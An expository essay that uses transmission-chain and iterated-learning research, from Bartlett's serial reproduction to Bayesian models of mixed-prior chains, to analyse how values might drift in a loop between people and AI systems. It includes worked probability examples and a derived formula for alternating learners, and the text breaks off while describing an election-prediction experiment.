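# Iterated learning and transmission chains as models of how people and AI shape each other's values

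## What are transmission chains and iterated learning, and how could they describe a loop between people and AI?

In a transmission chain, each participant receives what the previous one produced and passes on a version of it, as in the party game Telephone. Psychologists have used such chains since the early twentieth century to study how stories and pictures change as they pass from person to person. Iterated learning is a related idea from the study of language, in which each learner learns from the output of someone who learned the same way. Under certain conditions, a long chain of learners ends up reflecting what they were disposed to believe before they learned anything from it, regardless of what the first learner was taught.

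Researchers developed both ideas to describe people. Developers now train AI systems partly on what people write and on which answers people say they prefer. Many people also ask those systems questions, including moral ones, and may change their views as a result. The human–AI value loop is the cycle in which AI systems learn values from people and people adjust their values after using AI systems. "Values" here covers views about what is right or wrong and about what is worth wanting. If the loop is enough like a chain, we can use the theory of chains to predict where it leads.

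### Bartlett's retellings of a folk tale

Frederic Bartlett, a psychologist at Cambridge, described the best-known early chains in his book *Remembering* (1932). Wagoner (2015) recounts in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* that a participant read a text and wrote it out from memory 15 to 30 minutes later. Bartlett gave that version to a second participant, who read it and wrote it out in turn, and so on. He called this method serial reproduction.

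The most famous text he used was *War of the Ghosts*, a Native American tale that the anthropologist Franz Boas had learned from one of the last speakers of Kathlamet. Two young men go to a river to hunt seals and meet a war party in canoes, and one of the young men joins it. During the fighting he hears a warrior say that the young man has been hit, but he feels nothing and concludes that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells his story. At sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

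In one chain, a strange image gave way to a familiar one over several retellings. The black something became a "black thing" that rushed out of the man's mouth, and then a great black thing that flew out. Wagoner points out that a thing that "flew" from the mouth was already easier to read as a soul than one that "came out". The next change was larger, with the man's soul fleeing black from his mouth. Later versions dropped the blackness and kept the soul, which became a spirit that fled and then a spirit that left the world. In the last version nothing supernatural remained, and the man dies after a companion tells him that he will not. The ghosts had also disappeared, although Bartlett had kept them in the title. The time of death moved from sunrise to sunset and then back into the battle itself.

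Other material changed in similar ways. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings, stories tended to acquire a moral, and argumentative passages shrank to bare statements of conventional opinion. An Egyptian hieroglyph of an owl became a drawing of a black cat. The changes also depended on the participants. Bartlett compared an Indian group with an English one and found that each gave the story its own character, and that the Indian group elaborated it more.

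These results concern stories and drawings. When Bartlett introduced the method in *Experiments on Remembering* (1995, first published in 1932), he also listed institutions and modes of conduct, alongside stories and art forms, as things that successive people reshape until they take a form typical of the group. He did not run chains on modes of conduct, but later researchers came closer to this. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?*, a review of methods for studying how culture spreads, lists experiments that used serial reproduction to study how people maintain stereotypes and, in at least one case, values.

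Bartlett's evidence is thin by present standards. He printed selected chains in full and avoided statistics on principle, so his work shows what can happen to a text but not how often. *How memory biases affect information transmission*, a later mathematical treatment of serial reproduction, describes his materials as relatively uncontrolled and takes his results to suggest that chains change information in ways that reflect the biases of memory.

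### From remembering to learning

A child learning a language has a harder task than someone retelling a text from memory, because the child hears a limited number of sentences and has to work out a system that will produce others. *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Kirby, Cornish and Smith, 2008) defines iterated learning with such cases in mind, as a process in which an individual acquires a behaviour by observing a similar behaviour in another individual, who acquired it in the same way. In a later review, Kirby and his co-authors made the inference explicit, writing that the behaviour arises "through induction" from what the learner observes. People also learn many of their norms this way, by inferring them from particular reactions to particular acts.

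Linguists first used iterated learning to explain why languages have structure, in the sense that parts of a word or sentence correspond in a regular way to parts of its meaning. They proposed that this structure can arise without anyone designing it, because a language has to pass from one learner to the next and regular patterns survive this better than arbitrary ones.

Kirby and colleagues tested the proposal on people. They invented an "alien" language by randomly assigning a different written label to each of 27 pictures of coloured shapes in motion. The first participant studied about half of the pairs and then had to name every picture. The experimenters trained the second participant on a random half of the first one's answers, and repeated this process for ten generations in each of four chains. Participants did not know that their lessons came from another person. They thought they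 were copying the language as well as they could, and many did not notice that the test contained new pictures.

The random languages became easier to learn, and towards the end of some chains participants reproduced the whole language without error after seeing only half of it, because it had become regular. In one chain every object moving horizontally was "tuge", every spiralling object was "poi", and only the bouncing objects had different names for different shapes. The languages also lost distinctions, and the four chains finished with between two and five words each. In a second experiment the researchers removed duplicates from the training set, so that a word with several meanings reached the next learner with only one of them. Languages still became regular but kept many more words, and in one chain the words developed separate parts for colour, shape and movement. These experiments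 used only made-up words for pictures, but the useful lesson for values is that the outcome depended on the conditions of transmission as well as on the learners, since removing duplicates was enough to produce a different kind of language.

### Learning a norm from a few verdicts

The theory of iterated learning describes learners using probability. Suppose someone joins a community, wants to know how strict its norm of promise-keeping is, and considers only two hypotheses. Under the strict norm, breaking a promise is wrong even when keeping it has become a burden. Under the lenient norm, a serious burden is usually an excuse. She hears members judge three cases in which someone broke a promise that had become a burden to keep. They call two wrong and excuse the third.

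What she thinks before she hears any verdict is her *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis. Say that she gives the strict norm 20% and the lenient norm 80%. The *likelihood* is how probable the verdicts would be if a given hypothesis were true. If people under the strict norm condemn such acts 80% of the time, and people under the lenient norm 40% of the time, then these three verdicts have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 under the strict norm and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 under the lenient one. The *posterior* is what she believes after combining the two. Bayes' rule gives it, with *h* for a hypothesis and *d* for the data:

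p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". She multiplies the likelihood by the prior for each hypothesis, then rescales the products so they add up to 1. Her probability for the strict norm rises from 20% to 25%. A second newcomer, who started at 80% and heard the same three verdicts, rises to 84%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they still disagree about what the community believes.

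They differ in *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner favour some conclusions over others that fit the data equally well. A prior is an inductive bias written as probabilities. Every learner needs some inductive bias to get from a handful of cases to a general rule, so the word "bias" is not a criticism here.

How much the bias matters depends on the *bottleneck*, the limit on how much data passes from one learner to the next. With a wide bottleneck, the evidence largely overrides the prior. Three verdicts are a narrow bottleneck. If the newcomers had heard thirty verdicts in the same proportion, twenty condemning and ten excusing, the first would have reached 82% for the strict norm and the second 99%.

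This becomes iterated learning if the first newcomer settles on a norm, judges some cases herself, and becomes the only source for the next arrival. She gives the strict norm only a 25% probability, so she will more often settle on the lenient one, and her verdicts will then be milder than those she heard. The next arrival never hears the original three verdicts. The community's evidence enters the chain only once, but every learner brings a prior. This is the intuition behind the result that long chains of similar learners drift to their own biases.

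People may not learn like this. Oudeyer, Kachergis and Schueller (2019), in *Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development*, credit the Bayesian approach with making modellers state their assumptions, but they cite findings that people, especially children, often use shortcuts and ignore some of the information they have. They also object that a Bayesian learner chooses among hypotheses that the modeller has listed in advance. This objection has some force for values. The newcomer in the example can become stricter or more lenient, but she cannot conclude that a promise to a friend binds more than a promise to a company, because the modeller did not list that hypothesis. The model is much better for studying where people end up on a known scale than where new moral ideas come from.

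### The loop as a chain

Treating the human–AI value loop as a chain requires defining what counts as a learner, a piece of data and a generation. These definitions depend on how values pass between people and AI.

In a conversation, each turn is a generation, the message is the data, and whoever is reading it is the learner. The model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its answers) do not change during the conversation. So unless the product stores notes for later use, the chain continues beyond the conversation only through what the person takes away from it.

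When a developer trains a model on text that an earlier model wrote, the new model is the learner, each passage of text is a datum and each training run is a generation. People take part in this link if they edit the text or choose which passages to publish before the developer collects it.

When a model is trained on human ratings, the model is again the learner, but the data are judgements, such as which of two answers is better. A generation is one round of collecting these judgements and training on them. The raters pass on their own values, along with anything they have picked up from earlier models.

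A language model also has a prior in two senses, and arguments about the loop go wrong if they confuse the two. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) separates in-context learning, in which a model adjusts to its prompt while its weights stay fixed, from in-weight learning, in which training changes the weights. This is the closest distinction in the research literature. In a conversation, the model's prior is the disposition it has from training, such as how strict a view of promise-keeping it holds before the user says anything on the subject. In retraining, the prior is whatever shapes the response to new data, including the starting weights, the training method and any written rules the developer applies to the model's conduct. A model might be easily persuaded by a user who argues for leniency and yet be as strict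 as before after its next training run, because the developer's rules call for strictness. The reverse could also happen.

The Bayesian description fits learning within a conversation better than it fits retraining, where "prior" is a looser term. Zhu and Griffiths cite several papers that support reading in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference. But they also write that neural networks remain far from the theory's idealised Bayesian learners, and they connect that gap with the way models can degrade when developers train them on other models' output. What a model learns in retraining becomes the disposition it brings to its next conversations. Retraining can therefore change the model's prior, sometimes because a developer intends it to, whereas the standard theory assumes that learners' priors stay fixed while the material they pass on changes.

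*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* compares chains made up entirely of AI systems with Bartlett's work. In these chains, machines pass content back and forth between pictures and text, and the content drifts to generic motifs. The finding is about images, though, and no person takes a turn in the loop.

The value loop between people and AI has two kinds of learner. A chain whose learners have different priors is a mixed chain, and a mixed chain in which two kinds of learner take strict turns is an alternating chain. The classic proof covers neither, because, as Zhu and Griffiths explain, it assumes that every learner has the same prior and the same likelihoods, so the chain has only one set of biases to settle on. The proof therefore doesn't establish whether shared values move toward the models' biases when AI and human learners take turns. Suppose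 people start at 80% for the strict norm of promise-keeping and models at 20%, and each learns from the other's verdicts in turn. The chain might settle near the people's starting point, near the models', or somewhere in between, and the result could depend on how much each side defers to the other's verdicts.

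## Why do chains of similar learners end up at the learners' own biases?

The classic result covers the simplest kind of chain, in which every learner has the same prior and learns only from the previous learner. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that such a chain ends up at the prior if each learner picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability. They had languages in mind, but the proof doesn't depend on what the hypotheses are about, so it also applies to norms.

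### An example with two norms

Suppose a community has either norm A or norm B, and every newcomer gives A a prior probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. People give the verdict that matches their own norm 80% of the time. Each newcomer hears one verdict from the newcomer before her, works out her posterior, adopts a norm, and gives one verdict to the next newcomer.

If the verdict she hears favours A, her posterior for A is (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 0.90. If it favours B, her posterior for A is (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.37. A *sampling learner* adopts A with these probabilities.

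A newcomer whose teacher holds A has a 0.8 probability of hearing a verdict for A, in which case she adopts B about 9.7% of the time. She has a 0.2 probability of hearing a verdict for B, in which case she adopts B about 63.2% of the time. Her chance of adopting B is therefore 0.8 × 0.097 + 0.2 × 0.632, or about 0.204. The same calculation for a newcomer whose teacher holds B gives a chance of about 0.475 of adopting A.

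A chain at B is more than twice as likely to switch to A as a chain at A is to switch to B, but the probability of A doesn't rise to 100%, because switches away from A become more frequent as A becomes more probable. The chain settles at the learners' prior of 70% for A, where switches in the two directions are equally frequent (0.7 × 0.204 and 0.3 × 0.475 are both about 0.143).

A single chain of sampling learners keeps switching between the norms indefinitely. In the long run it spends about 70% of its time at A, and a learner far down the chain has a 70% chance of holding A whichever norm the first learner held. Griffiths and Kalish also analysed a very large population in which each newcomer learns from a randomly chosen member. There, 70% is the long-run share of people who hold A. The majority is smaller among verdicts, about 62% of which favour A, because people sometimes give verdicts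 that don't match their norm.

### The general proof

The norm that a newcomer adopts depends on her teacher's norm and on nothing further back. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a Markov chain. To describe one, we need the probability of moving from each hypothesis to each other one. If the teacher holds hypothesis *j*, the probability that the learner adopts hypothesis *i* is

q(i | j) = Σ_d p(i | d) × p(d | j)

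The sum runs over all the data *d* that the teacher might produce. Each term is the chance that she produces those data, multiplied by the chance that the learner adopts *i* after seeing them. This calculation gave 0.204 and 0.475 above.

A stationary distribution is a spread of hypotheses that one more step of the chain leaves unchanged. To see that the prior is one, suppose that the teacher's hypothesis already follows the prior. Her chance of producing the data *d* is then the average of p(d | j) over all hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Call this p(d). It is also the number by which a learner divides in Bayes' rule, so p(i | d) × p(d) equals p(d | i) × p(i). The learner therefore adopts *i* with probability

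Σ_d p(i | d) × p(d) = Σ_d p(d | i) × p(i) = p(i)

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis add up to 1. So if the teacher's hypothesis follows the prior, the learner's does too.

This shows that a chain at the prior stays there. A chain that starts somewhere else will approach the prior if it can move from any hypothesis to any other and isn't locked into a fixed cycle. By the standard theory of Markov chains, there is then only one stationary distribution, and every chain approaches it. The condition would fail if, for example, people always gave the verdict that matched their norm and the two norms never agreed about a case. Each newcomer would then copy her teacher exactly, and the first norm would last forever.

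The proof rests on these assumptions:

- All learners consider the same hypotheses, have the same prior, and produce data in the same way. Chains of learners with different priors behave differently.
- Each learner has the right likelihood, meaning that she knows how often verdicts match norms. Suppose that newcomers think verdicts match 95% of the time when the true figure is 80%. They then defer too much to what they hear, and the chain settles at about 59% A instead of 70%.
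- Each learner samples from her posterior.
- Each learner's only data come from the learner before. As Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *When extremists win*, point out, this rules out anyone checking what she hears against the world, and a chain that takes in outside data can settle elsewhere.

Griffiths and Kalish suggest reading a learner's "prior" as the amount of evidence the learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. They include anything that affects this amount, such as knowledge from other domains or limits on memory. A shared prior about norms could therefore come from a shared upbringing rather than being innate, provided that it stays the same while the chain runs. Their result applies as long as people's behavior is close to what Bayes' rule would give, even if people don't keep a list of hypotheses in their heads and update it.

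### How fast the prior takes over

In the two-norm example, the gap between the probability of holding A and 70% shrinks to about a third at each step (1 − 0.204 − 0.475 ≈ 0.32). If the first learner holds B, the second holds A with probability 0.475, the third with probability 0.63, and the fifth with probability 0.69, so after four steps the first learner's norm makes little difference.

Convergence is much slower when each learner gets more data. If each newcomer hears three verdicts instead of one, about 64% of the distance remains after each step. With ten verdicts, about 95% remains. At that rate, it takes a dozen learners to cover half the distance, and a learner five steps after one who held B still has only about a 17% chance of holding A.

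A wide bottleneck lets the evidence override a single learner's prior, but in a chain of sampling learners, the amount of data affects only how long the chain takes to settle, not where it settles. So if learners in a real process pass on a lot of data for only a few rounds, the theorem may be right about the long run but of very little use for predicting what happens in those rounds.

### Learners who pick the most probable norm

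If each newcomer instead always adopts the norm with the higher posterior, the chain no longer settles at the prior. This kind of newcomer is a *maximising learner*. Maximising is arguably the more sensible way to learn, since it gives each learner the best chance of identifying her teacher's norm.

If a teacher's verdict matches the teacher's norm 80% of the time, a verdict for B lowers the newcomer's posterior for A to 0.37, so she adopts B. After a verdict for A, she adopts A. Her norm therefore differs from her teacher's only when the verdict didn't match the teacher's norm, which happens 20% of the time whether the teacher holds A or B. The chain settles at 50% A, even though everyone in it starts out leaning toward A.

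If verdicts match only 60% of the time, a newcomer who hears a verdict for B still gives A a posterior probability of 0.61. She adopts A whatever she hears, so the chain goes to 100% A in one step and stays there. The same happens whenever verdicts are less reliable than the prior is strong, which here means below 70%.

Conditions between these extremes are more typical. Newcomers may hear two conflicting verdicts, or a verdict about a case that both norms treat alike. For example, a strict and a lenient norm of promise-keeping both condemn breaking a promise on a whim, so that verdict doesn't show which norm the speaker holds. The table compares the two kinds of learner, with a prior of 0.7 for A throughout.

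| What each learner hears | Share of A, sampling learners | Share of A, maximising learners |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict, matching 80% of the time | 70% | 50% |
| One verdict, matching 60% of the time | 70% | 100% |
| Two verdicts, each matching 80% of the time | 70% | 90% |
| One verdict, matching 95% of the time, but half of all cases are ones where the norms agree | 70% | about 95% |

A maximising learner's prior has no effect on her choice when the evidence is decisive, but fully determines it when the evidence is uninformative or too weak to outweigh the prior. For example, after two conflicting verdicts, a maximising learner always adopts A, while a sampling learner still adopts B 30% of the time.

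The exact strength of the prior also makes no difference over a wide range. In the last row of the table, any prior for A between 0.5 and 0.95 leads to the same 95%, so a slight preference for A has the same effect as near certainty. For sampling learners, by contrast, a prior of 0.51 would give 51%.

Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, used this kind of result to argue that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases. An earlier conference version by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths made the point about regularity in language, where a very small bias toward regular forms can grow as the language passes down the generations. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* adds that the strength of a learning constraint may therefore be unrelated to how strongly it shows up across the world's languages. The 2007 paper also argues that if weak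 and strong biases lead to the same languages, natural selection barely favors one over the other, so the genes behind the strength of a bias can drift.

Navarro and colleagues report that maximising learners tend to exaggerate the prior, and do so more when each learner sees less data. The effect can be large, as in a simulation by Griffiths and Kalish where learners chose among 260 small languages. Four of these were compositional, meaning that each part of an utterance stood for a part of the meaning, and the rest were holistic, with arbitrary utterances. The prior gave half the probability to the four compositional languages as a group and half to the others. When maximising learners each saw a single utterance, holistic languages disappeared from the chain. When each learner saw ten, holistic languages appeared only for short spells before the chain returned to a compositional one.

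This tendency has exceptions. In the first row of the table, a clear preference for A leaves no trace, even though each learner sees very little. Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017), in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, likewise conclude from a model and an experiment with made-up languages that learners' weak biases can strongly affect the structure of a language, and that strong biases can have weak effects. So we can't infer the strength of a bias from the end of a chain unless we know how the learners choose.

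It isn't obvious whether people sample or maximise. Griffiths and Kalish defend sampling by citing many experiments in which people match probabilities, giving each answer about as often as it is likely to be right, even though they would do better by always giving the likeliest one. They also mention that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a neural network's weights in training, can be interpreted as a form of maximising. If that interpretation holds for language models, retraining could magnify slight leanings, whereas a chain of sampling learners would not. Griffiths and Kalish did not test this conjecture.

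### Tests on people

To test the theorem on people, experimenters need a task for which they already know people's biases. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated learning*, chose the learning of functions, which are rules that relate one quantity to another. Earlier studies had found that people learn a rule most easily when the second quantity rises in a straight line with the first, and tend to guess such a rule before much training.

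On each trial, a participant saw a horizontal bar and moved a slider to set the height of a vertical bar. In the first 50 trials, which were for training, a third bar then showed the correct height. The next 50 were test trials without correction, and half of their horizontal bars had lengths that hadn't appeared in training. Each participant's test answers became the next participant's training data, but no participant knew that their answers would be passed on.

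The experimenters arranged 288 students in 32 chains of nine. Eight chains began with a rising line, eight with a falling line, eight with a U-shaped curve, and eight with lengths and heights paired at random. In 28 chains, participants were producing a rising line within a few generations. In the other four, they were producing a falling line when the experiment ended.

This is good evidence that people's biases can replace the starting material, even when that material was a clear rule of a different shape. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, which predicts a particular distribution, because Kalish and colleagues had no independent measure of how strongly their participants favoured rising lines. Sampling with a very strong bias would explain the 28 chains, but a moderate bias magnified by maximising would explain them just as well. The researchers acknowledge that they would have needed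 much more data to map the stationary distribution or to confirm that the chains had reached it. Some chains may not have reached it. Three of the four exceptions were among the eight chains that began with a falling line, so where a chain started probably still made a difference after nine generations.

Ferdinand and Zuidema, in *An experiment in iterated function learning*, repeated the experiment online with eight chains that all began from random pairs. Five chains reached the rising line, after 2.4 generations on average. The other three didn't clearly converge, although one seemed to be heading for a falling line. These three are weak evidence against the first result, because with only 32 participants the chains were much shorter than the originals. More interestingly, some participants hedged by giving answers that fitted more than one rule. Ferdinand and Zuidema take this as a sign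 of sampling, but can't tell whether people were sampling from every rule they considered possible or only from the few that seemed most likely. They suggest that people may fall somewhere between sampling and maximising.

Experiments on categories come closer to the numbers the theorem predicts. In *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006) showed participants pictures of amoebae whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small, giving eight possible amoebae. A "species" was any set of four. Some species follow a simple rule, such as "all those with black nuclei", and others have no short description. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people learn species defined by a single feature most easily.

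Participants saw two members of a species and picked the full species from 15 possible sets of four. The computer then drew two members from the set they had picked and showed these on a later trial. Each participant therefore formed a chain alone, learning from their own previous answer ten times. Everyone completed six of these chains, each starting from a different type of species. For comparison, other trials mixed in with these used examples that didn't depend on earlier answers.

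The researchers estimated the participants' prior from the choices they made when they saw particular examples. Species defined by a single feature had about 69% of the probability, species defined by two features had about 14%, and four other types shared the rest. A Bayesian model with this prior predicted how often participants would choose each type at each step, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the actual frequencies. All six starting points led to roughly the same mixture of types, with little change after the second or third step. To slow the process down enough to study it, the researchers ran a second experiment with three examples per trial, which left only five possible species. The estimated prior was similar, with about 65% for species defined by a single feature.

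These results fit sampling better than maximising. If everyone had shared this prior and always picked the most probable species, a participant who once chose a single-feature species would have kept choosing single-feature species until the end. Instead, choices stayed mixed in about the proportions of the prior. But participants who maximised and differed from one another could produce a similar mixture in the totals, so the evidence for sampling isn't conclusive.

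There are two other reasons to be careful with the very high correlation. The researchers estimated the prior from the same choices that made up the chains, although they did not fit it to how the chains changed over time. The agreement therefore mainly shows that people chose consistently and in the way the model describes. The researchers also excluded participants who were probably answering at random, which reduced the group in the first experiment from 117 to 69.

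The design also meets part of what the theorem assumes, because a person who learns from their own answers has the same prior as the teacher unless they change their mind along the way. Chains that run through several people may behave differently, and *The evolution of category systems within and between learners* argues that they should converge on simpler categories than single-person chains. The function experiments did use different people, but on a task where nearly everyone seems to have a similar bias.

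None of these experiments concerned values. The participants judged the heights of bars and the membership of imaginary species, and they had no stake in the answer and no one to argue with. Kalish and colleagues list social norms among the things that people pass on by iterated learning, and Griffiths and Kalish expect norms to end up tailored to people's biases, as languages do. But a newcomer to a real community may understand a norm and still think it is wrong, and then the judgments she passes on will depend on more than what she has inferred about the norm.

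## What happens when two kinds of learner take turns?

The proof that chains settle at the prior assumes that every learner has the same prior, but people and AI systems may well have different ones. Navarro and colleagues showed that a chain of learners with different priors often doesn't settle at the average of those priors. Learners with strong biases move the chain further than learners with weak ones, and their influence is sometimes far out of proportion to their numbers. The simulations and experiment dealt with grammar, jury votes, categories and a guess about an election, so they aren't direct evidence about values.

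### A strong bias against a weak one

In the first simulation, each learner hears ten sentences from the previous learner. Some follow a grammatical rule, such as a way of marking plurals, and the rest break it. The learner estimates how often speakers follow the rule and then produces ten sentences for the next learner. The same model would apply to a norm if each learner heard ten verdicts on broken promises and estimated how often people condemn breaking a promise.

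Her prior has to cover every possible rate from 0 to 100%. Navarro and colleagues describe it with a Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), whose two numbers work like counts of imaginary examples. A learner with a Beta(2, 1) prior behaves as if she had already heard two sentences that follow the rule and one that breaks it, so she expects a rate of 67%. A learner with a Beta(1, 10) prior expects 9%. Her bias is also stronger, because her prior is equivalent to eleven sentences rather than three.

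Each chain began with five sentences of each sort and ran for 20 sampling learners. Chains of Beta(2, 1) learners settled at following the rule 67% of the time, and chains of Beta(1, 10) learners at 9%, as the classic result predicts. Chains with equal numbers of both settled at 27%, below the 38% average of the two priors. The learners with the weak bias changed much more in the mixed chains, falling from 67% to 36%, while those with the strong bias rose only from 9% to 17.5%.

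The distribution of responses also looked nothing like a mixture of the two priors. *Model 16*, an online tutorial that uses code released by Navarro, reproduces this result. Compared with what the two priors would suggest, its mixed chain has too few learners who never follow the rule or who follow it most of the time, and too many who follow it at a low but non-zero rate.

A small minority with a strong prior can have a large effect on the chain. Navarro and colleagues simulated a population in which 95% of learners had a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, and 5% had a Beta(100, 1) prior, which strongly favours the rule. The average rate expected under these priors was about 52%, but the chain followed the rule almost 80% of the time.

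When all the learners were maximisers, the same 5% produced almost complete adoption by the hundredth learner. This happened because a maximising learner with a flat prior adopts the rate she has heard, so 95% of the population passes the rate on unchanged and only the minority shifts it.

### A formula for strict alternation

In these simulations, the two kinds of learner came in random order. Navarro and colleagues don't work out the case where the two kinds alternate, so the formula below and the numbers derived from it are original calculations, not published results.

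Call the two kinds H and A, for human and AI. Each has a *responsiveness*, the weight from 0 to 1 that it gives to what it is taught, with the rest going to its prior. Write these weights as wH and wA, the average views that the priors favour as mH and mA, and the average views at which the two kinds settle as vH and vA. Once the chain has settled,

vH = wH × vA + (1 − wH) × mH

vA = wA × vH + (1 − wA) × mA

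Putting the second equation into the first and collecting the terms in vH gives

vH = [wH(1 − wA) × mA + (1 − wH) × mH] / (1 − wA × wH)

The weight of A's prior in H's long-run view is therefore

wH(1 − wA) / (1 − wA × wH)

and H's own prior has the rest. The top line is the part of H's view that comes from A's prior in a single exchange. The division is needed because some of what H hears from A is H's own earlier view coming back, and that earlier view already contained some of A's prior.

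In the earlier example, where people start at 80% for a strict norm of promise-keeping and models start at 20%, the outcome depends heavily on the two weights.

| Responsiveness | Weight of the models' prior in people's view | People settle at | Models settle at |
|---|---|---|---|
| People 0.8, models 0.2 | 0.76 | 34% | 23% |
| People 0.5, models 0.5 | 0.33 | 60% | 40% |
| People 0.5, models 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 74% |

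The priors are the same in every row. In the top row, people defer heavily and the models hardly adjust, so people give up most of their original view. In the bottom row, people are still fairly open to persuasion, but the models mostly repeat what they learned from people, so people end up almost where they began. The learner that responds less to the other has more influence on the outcome. People move strongly toward the models' bias only when the models adjust little to their data and people don't resist the models.

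People end up closer to the models' prior than to their own only if wH is greater than 1/(2 − wA), which is quite a demanding condition. If the models never learn from people (wA = 0), people have to give them more than half the weight. If wA is 0.5, people have to give them more than two thirds. When both sides give each other the same weight, each stays closer to its own prior, however high that weight is, unless it is exactly 1. In that case, neither prior has any effect and the starting view lasts forever.

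The chain also settles quickly in these examples. Each full round, in which both sides take a turn, multiplies the remaining distance by wH × wA, leaving 16%, 25% and 47.5% of it in the three rows. If both sides gave a weight of 0.95 to what they heard, the chain would need about seven rounds to cover half the distance.

The formula does not depend on which learner is right. Navarro and colleagues make a similar point about their results, noting that someone who wants cultural influence more than accuracy does better with a strong bias than a weak one.

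### Checking the formula

The Beta learners' responsiveness follows from their priors, so we don't have to assume it. A learner who hears ten sentences and whose prior is worth three sentences gives the new ones a weight of 10/13, or 0.77. If her prior is worth eleven, the weight is 10/21, or 0.48. With these weights in the formula, the Beta(2, 1) learners settle at about 30% and the Beta(1, 10) learners at about 19% under strict alternation.

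We can test the same reasoning against the simulation published by Navarro and colleagues, where the order of learners was random. Each group's influence on the chain's average is its share of the learners multiplied by the weight its members give to their prior. When the groups are the same size, their influences are in the ratio 0.23 to 0.52. This puts the chain's average at 27% and the two groups at 36% and 17.5%, which exactly matches the simulation. The groups end up closer together under strict alternation than under random order because nobody learns from a member of their own group.

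The method also works for learners who choose between two norms, such as those in the example with a prior of 0.7 for norm A. Those learners kept about 32% of any difference between teachers at each step, so their responsiveness was about 0.32.

### Why more data can help the stronger prior

In a chain of identical sampling learners, the amount of data passed between learners affects only how fast the chain settles. In a mixed chain, it also affects where the chain settles, because more data reduces the influence of a weak prior much more than that of a strong one.

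Navarro and colleagues examined this in their fourth case study, where a belief can be any number and each learner passes on one or more noisy judgements of it. Half the learners had a prior centred on 0, which carried as much weight as one judgement. The other half had a prior centred on 1 and a third as wide, which carried as much weight as nine. As learners passed on more judgements, the two groups' beliefs moved closer together, but the group with the weaker prior did nearly all the moving.

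The weights explain why. With one judgement, the first group's responsiveness is 0.5 and the second's is 0.1. With ten, these rise to 0.91 and 0.53, so the first group gives its prior only 9% of the weight, while the second gives its own 47%. By the same calculation as before, the first group's average belief moves from 0.32 to 0.76, most of the way to the second group's prior, and the second group's falls only from 0.96 to 0.92.

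The 5% minority shows the same effect. Navarro and colleagues don't state how many sentences each learner passed on in that simulation, but 100 would put the chain at 78%, which fits their "almost 80%", while ten would put it at only 61%. They also calculated an average that weighted every learner by the number of imaginary examples in her prior, and found that the chain fell slightly short of it. That average is 86%, and the chain only approaches it as the amount of data grows without limit.

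In a loop between people and AI, one side may receive more data than the other. Someone might read thousands of a model's sentences on a subject while the developer collects only a handful of her ratings, or a developer might train a model on millions of people's writing while each of them rarely uses the model. If only one side receives more data, only that side becomes more responsive, and its prior has less influence on the result.

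### When a prior can move

The formula treats both priors as fixed, but retraining can change a model's prior. Suppose the model's prior moves a little toward its current view after each round, while people's prior stays the same. The model's view is always a compromise between its prior and what people teach it, so its prior keeps moving toward people's prior. In the long run, both sides settle at people's prior.

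This can take many rounds. With the weights in the top row of the table, the model's prior moves only 4% of the remaining distance per round, even if its latest view completely replaces its prior each time. At that rate, it needs about 17 rounds to get halfway. Over a few rounds, the model would still seem to have more influence.

Conversely, if a developer holds a model to the same written rules through every retraining, while each generation of people grows up with the views the last one reached, the model's prior is the one that survives. This too is a calculation from the simple formula rather than a finding about real systems, but it suggests that a bias someone deliberately renews may matter more in the long run than a stronger one that retraining can wear away.

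### When extremists don't win

In another part of the fourth case study, Navarro and colleagues (*When extremists win*) gave every learner her own prior and varied whether the most extreme learners were also the most confident. The chain narrowed the range of beliefs in all six conditions. It clearly moved the average belief in only one, from 0 to 1.4, where the extreme learners were more confident and most of them were on the same side. When confident extremists were equally common on both sides, their effects cancelled out. Navarro and colleagues think this is probably why earlier models by Ferdinand and Zuidema, whose learners had different but equally strong priors, showed no systematic distortion.

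Their third case study shows why a single number may not be enough to describe a learner. The learners sorted eight items, arranged along a line, into two categories. They judged each new item by its similarity to the examples they had seen, rather than by Bayesian inference, and they differed in how widely they generalised from an example. This gave them two biases, one for putting neighbouring items in the same category and one for making the categories unequal in size.

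Mixing the learners had little effect on how well neighbouring items stayed together. But it nearly erased the differences between learners in category size, and everyone produced the uneven categories that only the widest generalisers had strongly favoured. Navarro and colleagues write that they hadn't expected the two biases to behave so differently.

The narrowest generalisers formed perfectly coherent categories alone, but in the mixed chain they moved toward the others more than the others moved toward them. So the result a learner reaches alone, even one that suggests a strong bias, doesn't show how much it will influence another learner. A model might likewise have extreme views on a moral question when it learns only from its own answers and still give them up easily to a person who disagrees.

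Real learners can also change how much weight they give a source. Navarro and colleagues note that people may discount very confident opinions if they suspect the speaker is trying to influence them. In their unpublished early work, learners who could decide whom to trust often split into groups that communicated only among themselves. *Model 16* adds that these models leave out selection between ideas, which in real life has allowed germ theory to replace the more intuitive theory that bad air causes disease.

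### Australians and Americans on an election

For a test with people, Navarro and colleagues needed two groups with very different priors about the same question. They asked Australian students and American online workers who would be Australia's prime minister after the 2016 election, which hadn't yet happened. The options were Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten, who led the two main parties, and two retired prime ministers who weren't standing, John Howard of Australia and Gordon Brown of the United Kingdom.

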